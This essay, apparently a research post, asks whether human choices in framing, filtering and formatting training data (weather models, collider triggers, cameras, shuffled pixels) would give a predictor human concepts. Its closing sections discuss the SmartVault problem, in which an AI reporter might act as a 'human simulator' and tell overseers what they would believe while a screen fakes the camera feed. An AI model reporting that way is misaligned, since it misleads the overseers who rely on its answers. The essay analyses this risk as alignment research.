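Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, took a regional approach. Their system, ObsCast, covers land in the contiguous United States and Europe, and they train it in two stages:

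1. They hide a station's reading and train a network to reconstruct it from satellite images, radar and nearby stations. The network can then estimate the weather at any point on a grid with cells about 5 km across.
2. They use those estimates to train a second network, which forecasts the grid up to 18 hours ahead from the readings of the previous six.

ObsCast's first stage in effect builds a small reanalysis without a physics model. Zhao and colleagues kept about 800 American stations out of training, and the forecasts were also good there. At longer lead times, though, ObsCast's temperature errors along the Canadian border were substantially higher than those of an American physics-based model, probably because ObsCast doesn't track changes in the weather outside its region.

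Google's *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, September 2026) describes a hybrid global model. It still starts from an analysis, the up-to-date equivalent of a reanalysis, but also takes in hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. It learns to predict the analysis, station readings and satellite-based estimates of rain. Rasp and colleagues measure its error with the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises a forecast for assigning probability to values far from what happened.

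The table gives the main results, with the newest GraphDOP scores, which come from Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *AI-DOP*, an ECMWF newsletter article from the winter of 2025/26:

| System | Input | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's first prototype | Microwave, infrared and visible satellite readings | No other system | Plausible 12-hour forecasts in a few examples |
| GraphDOP, newest scores | Satellites, stations, balloons and other instruments | IFS at the same resolution, June 2022 | Temperature near the ground: initial error 1.8 degrees against 2.4, and ahead until day 4. Wind near the ground: ahead to day 10. Higher up outside the tropics: level for 24–36 hours, then behind |
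| ObsCast | Satellites, radar, stations and balloons | Two American physics-based models (HRRR and GFS) and ECMWF's (HRES) | Lower error near the ground at most times up to 18 hours. HRRR slightly better for temperature after 14 hours. Ahead on rain for 4–8 hours |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analysis and geostationary satellite images | WeatherNext 2, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (ENS) and its AI ensemble (AIFS ENS) | Temperature at unseen stations: error up to 30% below WeatherNext 2 and 40% below ENS. Upper air: about 5% below WeatherNext 2, and 10% below AIFS ENS in the first week |

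The comparison with AIFS ENS covers only six weeks in the summer of 2026, and Boucher and colleagues report higher errors for GraphDOP in winter. Still, it is fairly clear that networks can learn to forecast weather near the ground from observations alone about as well as physics-based models, at least for a day or so, and that models that use an analysis still give the best results for the upper air several days ahead. Rasp and colleagues also cite AIFS-DOP, a newer ECMWF system published in June 2026 that works from observations alone.

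### Choices that remain

Engineers have already calibrated the satellite data that McNally and colleagues call raw, and converted the readings into physical units. Scientists also chose which frequencies to measure according to what they wanted to know. Microwave instruments measure at around 50 GHz, where emission from oxygen reveals the temperature of the air, and at around 183 GHz, where emission from water vapour reveals humidity. Users then choose which channels to include. ECMWF's prototype used 17 of the more than 8,000 channels on one infrared instrument.

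Weather stations usually measure temperature about two metres above the ground and wind at about ten, so their readings mostly describe the air that people live in. Most stations are also in populated areas. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. To reduce these biases, they added "pseudo-stations" at 2,000 random locations for every hour of training data, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF forecasts. The biases shrank and the forecasts at real stations kept out of training did not get worse, but part of the station data now came from a physics model.

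A physics model can also affect which real readings stay in a dataset. Jin and colleagues first remove values beyond world weather records. They then subtract ERA5's values from a year of readings at each station and fit a normal curve to the differences. Software searches outwards from the tails of the curve for a large gap and flags everything beyond it as a probable error. It could in principle flag a real cold snap that ERA5 missed, though requiring a gap makes this less likely.

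GraphDOP's developers used a similar check on some of their station data. They acknowledge that this makes the dataset partly dependent on ERA5, and they hope to remove the check later. ObsCast uses a part of Jin and colleagues' collection that was not compared with ERA5.

Conventional forecasting also discards many good readings. According to McNally and colleagues, assimilation systems thin out dense observations and reject some that are hard to relate to the physics model's variables, including many infrared readings from cloudy areas. A network trained directly on observations can use these discarded readings, which removes one human influence. To prevent overfitting, GraphDOP's developers drop a quarter of the satellite readings and half of the others during training, but software picks them at random, so this selection can't favour any kind of weather.

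Developers also decide which errors matter. GraphDOP's training objective multiplies each channel's squared error by a fixed weight that the developers chose. Many of the satellite channels measure the stratosphere, which leaves relatively little weight for the lower atmosphere, where most weather happens. ObsCast predicts only five quantities and sorts hourly rain into nine ranges, from under 0.1 mm to over 100 mm.

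Some of the data are closer to labels than to sensor readings. At some stations, a person looks at the sky and estimates how much of it is cloudy. WeatherNext 3 also learns from a database that lists the locations and strengths of tropical cyclones, so people have already decided what counts as a cyclone.

Even what counts as an observation is unclear. Some wind data come from tracking features in successive satellite images, and a physics model usually helps to estimate the features' height. GraphDOP's developers first left these data out because they relied on a physics model, but included them in a later version.

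### Do the models represent storms?

In *Learning from nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that GraphDOP represents recognisable weather. They first compared its predictions of clouds for an infrared instrument, a visible-light instrument and ground stations. The clouds had consistent shapes in all three, even over parts of the South Pacific that rarely have station reports. This suggests that the network uses the same representation of cloud for all the instruments.

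GraphDOP also models the instruments. Some satellites scan from side to side and look through more air towards the edge of the scan, which can shift their readings by about 10 degrees, more than many weather signals do. GraphDOP receives the viewing angle for each reading it predicts. When Lean and colleagues set every angle to straight down, the edge effect vanished from the predictions and the patterns of warm and cold air became visible. The network had separated the weather from the effect of the viewing angle, which depends on how people designed the instrument.

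In another experiment, they trained a version whose only input was infrared images from satellites that cover one side of the Earth. It located the jet stream and a deep low-pressure system south of Iceland, although the images measure neither wind nor pressure directly. On the side the satellites don't cover, its predictions fell back towards average conditions and missed deep storms in the North Pacific.

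This is good evidence that the network learned how clouds, pressure and wind are related. But it was trained to predict pressure and wind, among other things, so it received those two concepts from the instruments. The experiment can't show whether a network trained to predict only the images would have developed a variable for pressure. Lean and colleagues also judged the model by its output, without probing its internal activations.

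In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) calculated the derivative of a forecast with respect to each input reading, which shows how much the forecast would change if that reading changed slightly. For the pressure in Ireland during a storm in November 2022, the readings that most affected the one-day forecast came from just west of Ireland, where the storm was. For two- and three-day forecasts, they came from farther west, around the low-pressure systems that were moving east. GraphDOP had evidently learned how storms travel, though Laloyaux and colleagues call parts of their interpretation speculative.

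ECMWF has also checked GraphDOP's output against a law it was never given. Away from the equator, large-scale winds high up roughly balance the slope of the pressure field against the effect of the Earth's rotation. If *u* and *v* are the eastward and northward winds and Φ is the geopotential, which measures the height of a pressure surface, then the strength of the rotation effect is

*f* = (*v* ∂Φ/∂*x* − *u* ∂Φ/∂*y*)/(*u*² + *v*²)

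Researchers can calculate *f* from a model's winds and heights and compare it with the true value, which depends only on latitude. *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* (Meteorological Technology International) reports that researchers made this kind of check on a reanalysis produced by observation-driven machine learning. They found physically coherent relationships, but humidity was too high in dry regions. A network can also pass the test without an internal variable for *f*, because accurate predictions of winds and heights will satisfy the formula.

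The most direct evidence about internal variables comes from GraphCast, a weather model trained on reanalysis. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some features matched phenomena meteorologists recognise, including tropical cyclones. When the researchers changed the cyclone feature, the predicted storm changed in a physically sensible way.

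Other work on AI weather models is more cautious. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) warns that a feature can matter to the forecast without matching any recognisable atmospheric quantity. A feature named after a physical process can also improve a forecast without acting as that process. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes these models' internal state as having "no obvious correspondence to observable physical quantities".

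Every number in GraphCast's training data belongs to a variable that scientists named. If some of GraphCast's important features still have no name, then training a model on data organised entirely around human concepts doesn't guarantee that the model will be organised around them.

### What a collider throws away

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, bunches of protons cross inside a detector up to 40 million times a second. In the run that began in 2022, a crossing in the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, typically produced dozens of collisions. No computer system could store all the resulting data, so each detector has a trigger, which selects the crossings to keep.

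The CMS trigger works in two steps. Custom electronics have about 4 microseconds to decide whether to keep each crossing, and they keep around 100,000 per second, or 1 in 400. A large group of computers then examines these in more detail and saves a few thousand per second in full, or roughly 1 in 10,000 of the original crossings.

Physicists write several hundred conditions for this selection. One accepts a crossing if it contains a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, with enough momentum at right angles to the beam. They use this condition because heavy particles such as the Higgs boson often decay into products with a lot of sideways momentum, while ordinary collisions mostly produce particles with little. A new particle that decayed only into slow-moving products might fail every condition, and no later analysis could recover the discarded data.

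CMS also uses a technique called data scouting, which saves many more crossings but keeps a much smaller record of each. This makes the data less dependent on the full trigger conditions, but each record lists particles that software has already identified using physicists' theory, instead of the detector's original signals.

In 2024, CMS began using two anomaly-detection triggers, which select crossings because they are unusual, whether or not they match a predicted process. Both use autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers and learn to restore it. If *x* is the input and *x̂* is the restored version, a simple anomaly score is

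score = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

An autoencoder trained on ordinary collisions reconstructs them well, so a high score suggests an unusual one. The trigger keeps crossings that score above a threshold, which physicists set to limit how many it accepts.

Both triggers learn from "zero-bias" data, which are real crossings that CMS recorded regardless of what they contained. The physicists therefore don't need labels, or simulations of particles that they hope to find. The two triggers differ in how much interpretation comes before the network:

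- AXOL1TL receives a list of up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four muons and four electrons or photons, along with the momentum that seems to be missing. To run within about 50 nanoseconds, it calculates its score from the compressed numbers and skips the restoring step.
- CICADA receives 252 energy totals from a grid of 18 by 14 regions around the detector, which is much closer to a picture. A smaller network, trained to reproduce the autoencoder's score, runs in the trigger itself.

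Both therefore depend less on predictions about new particles, but AXOL1TL still depends on physicists' categories for known ones. The choice of input and the design of the network also affect what counts as unusual. A faulty part of the detector can also produce data that look unusual.

### Concepts from physics

Weather and collider data contain many scientific categories but almost none of the everyday ones that affect internet video, such as cups, dogs and birthday parties. A reading of "temperature at two metres" or a list of muons already uses concepts that took physicists centuries to develop, so a network that uses those concepts may only be using what its input supplied. But physicists kept these concepts partly because they are useful for prediction, so a network might have reason to develop something similar from less processed readings. CICADA, which takes a grid of energies as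 input, would be a better place to look for this than AXOL1TL, which takes a list of particles.

Scientists also put unusual effort into measuring how their own choices affect the data. For *A comparison of observing system experiments with the physics based IFS* (2026), ECMWF researchers withheld one class of instruments at a time, such as all the microwave or all the infrared ones, and measured how the forecasts changed. Laloyaux and colleagues adapted another ECMWF method to estimate how much each kind of observation reduces GraphDOP's forecast error.

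At the LHC, physicists can use the zero-bias data to check what the ordinary triggers discard, which is impossible for scenes nobody filmed. The check works only for common events, though. A process that happens once in a trillion crossings will almost certainly be missing from the random sample, so physicists still need a trigger that selects it.

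## Could a dataset exist that humans have not shaped?

When CMS records zero-bias data, it keeps a proton crossing regardless of what happened in it, but people still designed the detector and decided what it should measure. Whether such data count as free of human shaping depends on how strict the standard is. Three standards seem reasonable:

- No human cause: the data would have been the same whatever people had done.
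- No human concepts in the selection: people can build the sensor and switch it on, but nobody uses an idea such as "cup" or "interesting" to decide what to record or keep.
- No head start: human concepts are no easier to learn from the data than from a random sample of the world.

No dataset can meet the first standard, because it is a truism that all data are shaped by human choices. A tree grows its rings without help, but they become training data only after someone has picked a tree, taken a core and decided how to turn the wood into numbers.

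Researchers can use the other two standards to distinguish between datasets. To test for a head start, they could train the same network on the dataset and, separately, on a random sample of equal size, then compare how many labelled examples a probe needs to recognise cups. The random sample would also contain some cups, because people put cups in the world, so the test would show only whether the way the data were gathered made cups easier to learn.

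| Candidate | No human concepts in the selection? | No head start? |
|---|---|---|
| A camera placed at random | Yes, if nobody throws away dull footage | Yes, or very nearly |
| Noise from a sky survey | Only if nobody removes the stars | Yes, but there is almost nothing to learn |
| A robot that chooses its own views | Depends on what its designers reward | Probably fails |
| An animal's sensory nerves | Depends on the experiment | Probably fails |

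### Cameras, telescopes, robots and nerves

Even a random sample requires someone to choose what to sample from. Suppose software places cameras by picking a latitude and a longitude, with every value equally likely. Half the cameras will land more than 45 degrees from the equator, although those regions make up only 1 − sin 45°, or 29%, of the Earth's surface. Giving every square kilometre the same chance fixes this, but it puts about 70% of the cameras in the sea. Giving every room in the world the same chance would produce many images of household objects such as cups.

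Attempts to choose camera views neutrally often still rely on a human concept. *Learning Where to Look* (2017), a paper on choosing views of computer-modelled rooms, includes "random cameras" as a baseline. Software picks a random point in the room and a random direction, but rejects any point inside the box around an object, so someone must already have decided what the objects are. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (2023) describes software that generates landscapes. Its developers chose camera heights to match the view of "a creature or person". The software also picks the one of ten random views in which distances vary most, to get more interesting content.

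*Places in the Wild* (Greene, 2026) may be the nearest thing to a real-world image dataset without human framing. At each of 810 locations, a camera on a tripod took a picture every 5 degrees around a full circle, plus 12 more at other elevations. Nobody framed the individual pictures, but the locations cover 260 categories of scene that people have names for. The dataset is still much less selective than photo-sharing sites, which may favour faces, buildings and panoramas over sky, ground and feces, according to *Natural images from the birthplace of the human eye* (2011).

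A telescope pointed at an apparently empty patch of sky records mostly noise, from the random arrival of light and from its own electronics. To isolate the noise, astronomers have to identify and exclude stars and galaxies, so human concepts determine which data they keep. Software could instead keep whole patches at random, including any stars and satellite trails. Where the readings are independent of one another, earlier ones don't help predict later ones, so the best a predictor can do is give the same spread of values every time, which requires no categories for what exists.

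Nobody has to aim a robot that chooses where to look, but its designers have to give it some basis for choosing. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018), a robotics paper, cites earlier work on rewarding a machine for "learning progress". A simple version of this reward is the drop in prediction error:

reward = old error − new error

A robot rewarded for reducing its prediction error earns nothing by watching a blank wall, where the error is already close to zero, or television static, where the error stays high however long it watches. If the error for a rolling ball falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the robot earns 0.1 and keeps watching the ball. The robot's footage would probably make objects easier to learn than footage from random cameras, even if its designers never thought about objects.

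An animal's eyes evolved, so no engineer chose the format of the signals in its optic nerve. Human choices enter when researchers record neural activity. Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, analysed the activity of 110 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse. Without labels, their method recovered the angle of the stripes the mouse was watching, with a correlation of 0.85. But experimenters had shown the stripes on a screen at six chosen angles, so much of the variation in the data came from their concept of orientation.

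In recordings from a mouse in a field, no human would have chosen what the mouse looked at. The recordings could still give a learner a head start on human concepts, because the mouse would turn towards food, other mice and approaching cats, and people have words for all of these.

### How far a filter moves the data

For a simple yes-or-no filter, there is an exact measure of how much the selection changes the data. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of drawing clip *x* from the original pool, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the filter keeps that clip and 0 if it doesn't. The filter keeps a fraction *p* = Σ *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*) of the pool. Dividing by *p* makes the probabilities of the remaining clips add up to 1 again:

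*Q*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*)/*p*

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses the same expression for a language model whose answers have to pass a check. The usual measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) log₂[*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)]

Every clip in the filtered set has *f*(*x*) = 1, so *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) is 1/*p* for all of them. The average of a constant is that constant, which leaves

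*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = log₂(1/*p*)

A coin example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) provides a check. Someone tosses a fair coin *n* times and reports heads if any toss lands heads. As *n* grows, the report is almost always heads, and its divergence from a single fair toss approaches 1 bit. A filter that keeps only heads rejects half the tosses, so its divergence is log₂(1/0.5), which is also 1 bit.

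NVIDIA's pipeline kept about 4% of its clips, so the divergence is log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits per clip. A compression scheme designed for the original pool would use an average of 4.6 more bits on each surviving clip than one designed for the filtered set. A five-second clip stored at one megabit per second takes up 5 million bits, about a million times as much.

A small divergence does not mean that a filter hardly matters. Beirami and colleagues mention that people who adjust language models want a small divergence because it implies that the model has largely kept its abilities, but the formula for a filter depends only on how much data it keeps, not on which data. Suppose a filter calculates a checksum from each clip's pixels and keeps the clip if the checksum is divisible by 25. That also keeps 4% and scores 4.6 bits, but a network trained on those clips would learn much the same things as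 before, only from fewer examples. A filter that kept only clips of dogs could have the same score.

The effect can also be large when the score is low. If 1% of the clips show snow and a filter removes all of them, the divergence is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, yet the network is trained on no clips of snow.

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) averages over the clips that survived the filter, but a predictor in use will meet events from the original distribution, so the relevant quantity is *D*(*P*‖*Q*). This is infinite if the filter removed any clips, because those clips have zero probability in the filtered set. Networks usually generalise well enough to avoid such an extreme failure, but the 4.6-bit figure doesn't measure how well they generalise.

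Deduplication falls outside the formula, because whether a clip survives depends on what else is in the pool. Take a pool with 1,000 copies of one clip and a single copy of another. Deduplication leaves one of each, which is 2 out of 1,001, so the formula would give 9 bits. But the first clip's probability has gone from 1,000/1,001 to 1/2 and the second's from 1/1,001 to 1/2, and the true divergence is

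½ log₂(0.5005) + ½ log₂(500.5) ≈ 4 bits

The formula does not cover the choice of what to film, because calculating *p* requires an original pool, and there is no pool of everything that people could have filmed. It therefore covers only the filters that developers write down.

### Shuffled pixels and missing infrared

People also choose the format of the data, which can greatly affect a network without adding or removing any information. Suppose someone applies the same random rearrangement of pixels to every picture in a dataset. The pictures would look like static, but anyone who knew the rearrangement could restore them perfectly.

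Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained convolutional and fully connected networks on original and shuffled pictures. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so it assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel and makes no such assumption.

| Pictures | Convolutional, original → shuffled | Fully connected, original → shuffled |
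|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% → 98.2% | 98.7% → 98.6% |
| Clothes | 94.3% → 89.6% | 91.0% → 90.9% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 88.9% → 57.3% | 59.3% → 59.3% |

Algebra explains the last column. The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies the picture **x** by a table of weights *W*. If *S* is the shuffle, the network receives *S***x** instead. The weights *WS*⁻¹, which are the old weights in a different order, then give exactly the same result, since *WS*⁻¹*S***x** = *W***x**. Training starts from random weights, for which every order is equally likely, so on average the shuffle makes no difference.

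On CIFAR-10, shuffling eliminated the convolutional network's advantage. The network still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing, and it still confused cats with dogs more than any other pair.

Transformers can work without the assumption about neighbours. They usually receive a picture as square patches, which keeps nearby pixels together. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) shuffled nearly all the pixels before cutting pictures into patches, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. They then gave other transformers each pixel separately, with no information about its position relative to the others. On a set of small pictures in 100 categories, one of these transformers classified 86.4% correctly, compared with 83.7% for the same network given patches of two by two pixels. The drawback is that the computation required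 rises steeply with the number of separate inputs.

Researchers can work out the original layout of shuffled pictures because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Rahman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, used correlations between pairs of pixels to restore scrambled pictures of overlapping round shapes and to establish that the pictures were two-dimensional. Efe and Ozakin did the same for handwritten digits, with a correlation of 0.995 between restored and original pictures at 15 by 15 pixels. When they split every pixel into its eight bits and shuffled all 1,800 bits, the correlation was still 0.944.

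Efe and Ozakin's method can't tell a picture from its mirror image. It also assumes that nearby points are related and that the statistics are the same all over the picture. Efe and Ozakin took both assumptions from the properties of physical space, and they warn that the method may distort data that only partly fit them.

Blocking infrared light is a different kind of choice, because nobody can undo it after recording. Suppose two scenes differ only in whether the infrared lamp on a remote control is on. An ordinary camera with a good infrared filter produces the same file for both. A network gives the same output for identical files, so training can't teach it to tell them apart. In other scenes, it could only guess whether the lamp is on from a visible cue that tends to accompany it, such as a thumb on a button.

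A flexible predictor with enough data could thus overcome an awkward format, while lost information limits every predictor. Neither the choice of format nor the choice of what to leave out has to pass on a concept. The usual layout of pixels does make it easier to learn that some points in the picture are close together, but that is also true of points in the scene.

### The ugly duckling

Even if somebody found data with no human influence, a learner would still have to decide which things in them are alike. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem of 1969 shows that the data alone can't determine this.

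The proof is short for three objects. Call them *A* and *B*, which are swans, and *C*, which is a duckling. With no prior view about which groupings are sensible, every possible class counts equally. Each object is either in a class or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes:

{ }, {*A*}, {*B*}, {*C*}, {*A*, *B*}, {*A*, *C*}, {*B*, *C*}, {*A*, *B*, *C*}

The two swans share {*A*, *B*} and {*A*, *B*, *C*}. *A* and the duckling share {*A*, *C*} and {*A*, *B*, *C*}, while *B* and the duckling share {*B*, *C*} and {*A*, *B*, *C*}. Every pair shares exactly two classes, so by this count a swan is as similar to the duckling as to the other swan. With *n* objects, a class that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 objects, so every pair shares 2^(*n*−2) classes.

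Similarity appears only when some classes count for more than others, and somebody or something has to supply those weights. If {*A*, *B*} has a weight of 5 and every other class has a weight of 1, the two swans score 6 with each other and each scores 2 with the duckling. If stripes have enough weight, a barber's pole is more like a zebra than a horse is.

A neural network's weights depend partly on its design, such as a convolutional network's small filters, and partly on its training objective, both of which people choose. For example, if a predictor is trained to minimise the average squared error over all pixels, mistakes on small objects count for little. A diamond 20 pixels across fills about 0.02% of a high-definition frame, so predicting it wrongly would barely raise the error unless the diamond affects something bigger later on.

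This extends the objection from the data to the learner, but it has the same gap. The theorem shows that a learner needs some weighting, not that the weighting has to be human. Any animal, human or not, lives longer if it treats the next tiger as similar to the last one. Engineers supplied the assumption that nearby points are related, but it works because of how space is arranged. Designers usually supply general preferences like this, and the network then treats things as similar when grouping them helps it predict.

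### Alien messages

People who try to create data without human conventions discover how many of their own they had overlooked. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message of 1,679 bits into space. According to Science News, the bits form a picture when arranged in rows of 23 but look like a random mess at other widths. The astronomers left a clue in the length, since 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. Recipients would still have to expect a picture made of rows.

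In late June 2022, a member of LessWrong posted a file as a supposed alien message, in a contest inspired by Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message". Readers had two weeks to find the process that had produced it, and they took two days. The file contained 2,095 numbers, beginning with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. A program read through the list and added new numbers to the end:

1. It looked at the next two numbers, *a* and *b*.
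2. If both were between −2 and 2, it added *ab* + 1, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* to the list and moved on two places.
3. Otherwise it added *a*/2 and moved on one place.

The first pair is 1.3 and 2.1. Since 2.1 is too large, the program adds 0.65. The next pair also contains 2.1, so the program adds 1.05. The third pair is −0.5 and 0.65, which gives 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. Readers noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones and others came in pairs with opposite signs. The winning program reproduced the file exactly.

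Some readers complained that the task was too easy because the file stored its numbers in double-precision floating point, a standard computer format. Once they guessed this, they could read the bits as a list of ordinary decimals. The organiser regretted the choice, and also pointed out that the file contained every number the process had produced, not just a few measurements from a much larger system, which is all the predictor in the SmartVault has.

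*Challenge*, a later and harder puzzle, removed some of that help. A program of similar length generated its file using only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, and took nearly ten minutes to run. The setter expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and nobody who replied to the post gave a solution. Without a familiar format and simple links between nearby numbers, a short program can be extremely hard for people to find. One reader advised future setters to question three-colour vision, eight-bit groups and even binary digits, since all of them suit human bodies or computers.

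Another LessWrong puzzle disguised a picture as the output of an alien sensor. Its setter stored the picture as a colour mosaic with 24 bits per reading, added a check bit after every six bits, and then added random noise. A solver grouped the bits wrongly but could still make out an image, which turned out to be a stock photograph of a bismuth crystal. The solver also found square blocks left by JPEG compression, but at first mistook them for part of the alien sensor's colour filter. The setter had not checked whether the photograph had once been a JPEG.

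The solver then estimated how far the file could be compressed. The smallest estimate was about 742,000 bytes, 63% of which would encode the random noise. The program to unpack it would contain useful information about the file format but no useful representation of the crystal. Modelling the crystal's shape would take more space than it saved on a single picture, though the solver thought it might save space overall with dozens or hundreds of pictures from different angles.

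## Do human choices in the data undercut the thought experiments?

To undercut the SmartVault argument, human choices would have to give the predictor something like a human ontology. Nobody seems to have published a full argument that they do, but one can assemble it from parts. Its core is Lao's claim that framing and selection supervise a model, extended to a conclusion about alignment that Lao does not draw:

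1. People's choices shape every dataset that developers could use to train a predictor.
2. Human concepts guide those choices, so the data contain regularities that match the concepts.
3. A predictor lowers its error by representing those regularities, so it learns the concepts.
4. If a predictor has learned human concepts, its internal variables correspond to them in a simple way.
5. Therefore ontology mismatch will not arise.

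People shape every dataset, but nothing about the predictor's ontology follows from that alone. Human concepts guide only some of the choices. A photographer who centres a terrier is thinking about a dog, but an engineer who divides pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 samples isn't thinking about anything in the scene. How much a predictor learns from the choices that do involve concepts is an empirical question, and some evidence supports the objection.

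The step from learning human concepts to having variables that match them is weaker. Christiano and colleagues want examples of failure in which the AI clearly understands the question, for instance because it can predict what people would say about diamonds in almost any hypothetical situation. Such an AI has our concepts in one sense, but a system can know a concept as a fact about people without using it to understand anything else. A historian of astrology can predict what an astrologer will say about someone born under Leo without using star signs to predict anything other than what astrologers will say.

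### When human concepts help with prediction

The best case for the objection is that human concepts become useful for prediction when people have arranged the data around them. Suppose that in a collection of home videos, a dog and a blown leaf move off in opposite directions, and the person filming follows the dog 95% of the time. A predictor that can't tell dogs from leaves has to give each direction a probability of one half, which costs it 1 bit per clip. A predictor that can tell them apart pays an average of

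−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The distinction saves 0.71 bits every time this happens. If the camera were fixed to a lamp post, there would be no camera movement to predict, but telling dogs from leaves would still help to predict how the dog and the leaf move.

Evidence suggests that training data affect how closely a network's concepts match people's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared people's choices of the odd one out among three images with the similarities between images in many networks. A network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's choices, but its training data and objective had a much larger effect. The networks represented some concepts well, such as food and animals, but did not represent royal and sports-related objects well.

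This supports the idea that a predictor's ontology depends on the data people give it. But datasets also differ in content and in whether they have labels or captions, so the result doesn't show that framing and selection made the difference. Networks also learned a good deal from head-camera footage, which had no photographer choosing the shots.

The argument also works best for things that people film on purpose. The SmartVault's owners most need the predictor to have a simple variable for whether a camera is showing a false picture, but people seldom film a screen held in front of another camera's lens.

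### One possible case is enough

Christiano and colleagues could fully accept this best case, because they never claimed that a mismatch was likely. They treat their research as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a possible predictor for which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder loses the round unless the breaker's description is inconsistent or the training would work after all. The method must not fail if a predictor reasons in the way described, "regardless of how likely that is".

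A builder who used this objection would have to show that human-shaped data make a mismatch impossible to win the round. The notation in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an earlier sketch of the problem by Paul Christiano, helps show why this is hard. A person's model of the world has a set of possible states *S*, a probability *P*(*s*) for each state, and a function *O* that gives the observation each state would produce. The AI has its own states *S*′, probabilities *P*′ and function *O*′. The two models share only Ω, the set of possible observations. People who design and aim cameras decide what is in Ω and which observations end up in the training set, but they don't decide what is in *S*′.

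To predict as well as the person's model, the AI's model only has to give every observation the same total probability. Suppose the person's model of one camera frame has three states:

| State | Probability | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, lens clear | 0.98 | Diamond |
| Diamond gone, lens clear | 0.01 | Empty pedestal |
| Diamond gone, screen in front of lens | 0.01 | Diamond |

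The camera then shows a diamond with probability 0.99. A model with a hundred equally likely states, 99 of which produce a picture of a diamond, predicts the frame just as well, and none of its states has to mean that a thief has the diamond. Longer footage rules out many such models. For example, the screen might tear an hour later and reveal the empty pedestal, which a model with no variable for the screen would predict poorly. But more footage only narrows the choice to models that predict well, and a model can do that without being one that people would understand.

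The Game of Life example from the first section is one such case, because the predictor receives the same counts as the observers but still represents the game in terms of cells.

This reply may not satisfy someone who wants to know what the next few video models will be like. Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another, but such a reader can reasonably reject that standard. Christiano and colleagues also say many optimists seem to expect honest reporting to be easy, perhaps because ontology mismatch "will never really come up". The objection is a reason to share that hope, but it can't replace a training method that would work if the hope is wrong. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

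### Detail below the level of concepts

Even if people aim the camera at a diamond, training doesn't reward the predictor for identifying it as a diamond. The predictor's score depends on all of the roughly 6.2 million numbers (1,920 × 1,080 × 3) in a high-definition colour frame, while the owners' question about the diamond has a yes-or-no answer.

A cut diamond has more than fifty small flat faces. If the stone turns by one degree, light reflecting off a face turns by two, so glints appear and vanish all over it. A person just sees sparkle, but a predictor can lower its error by tracking the angle of every face to every lamp. In a tighter shot, the glints cover more pixels, so this tracking lowers the error more. Here, a framing choice based on a human concept increases the benefit of modeling detail that people ignore.

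Extra detail does not by itself create a mismatch, as the earlier example with a billion positions showed. Translation becomes difficult if the predictor gets the glints right through a tangle of shortcuts, none of which represents a face or a stone. A predictor trained on footage of a diamond could learn such shortcuts, or it could learn to represent the stone and its faces.

### A view made for human eyes

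Human choices might even favour the human simulator. The SmartVault's owners put the camera where a person would want to look, so the video contains most of what a person would use to reach a conclusion and may contain little else. That makes the human simulator's task easier. In the table above, someone who sees a diamond on camera should be about 99% sure (0.98/0.99) that it is there. The human simulator gives the same answer even when the predictor's variables represent the screen.

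Christiano and colleagues rely on this convenience in their Game of Life example. The direct translator stores the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, and they expect the human simulator's length to grow more slowly. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the direct translator needs one unit of description per cell and the human simulator needs 100 times the square root of the number of cells:

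| Cells in an object | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

A penalty on length would favour honesty in the first row and the human simulator in the second. Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about computing time. They assume that calculating what the observers see takes little work, because observations "are created by humans for humans", and that observers whose objects are very large would use coarser instruments. So their example already includes instruments designed around human needs, which is part of why the human simulator needs little computing time.

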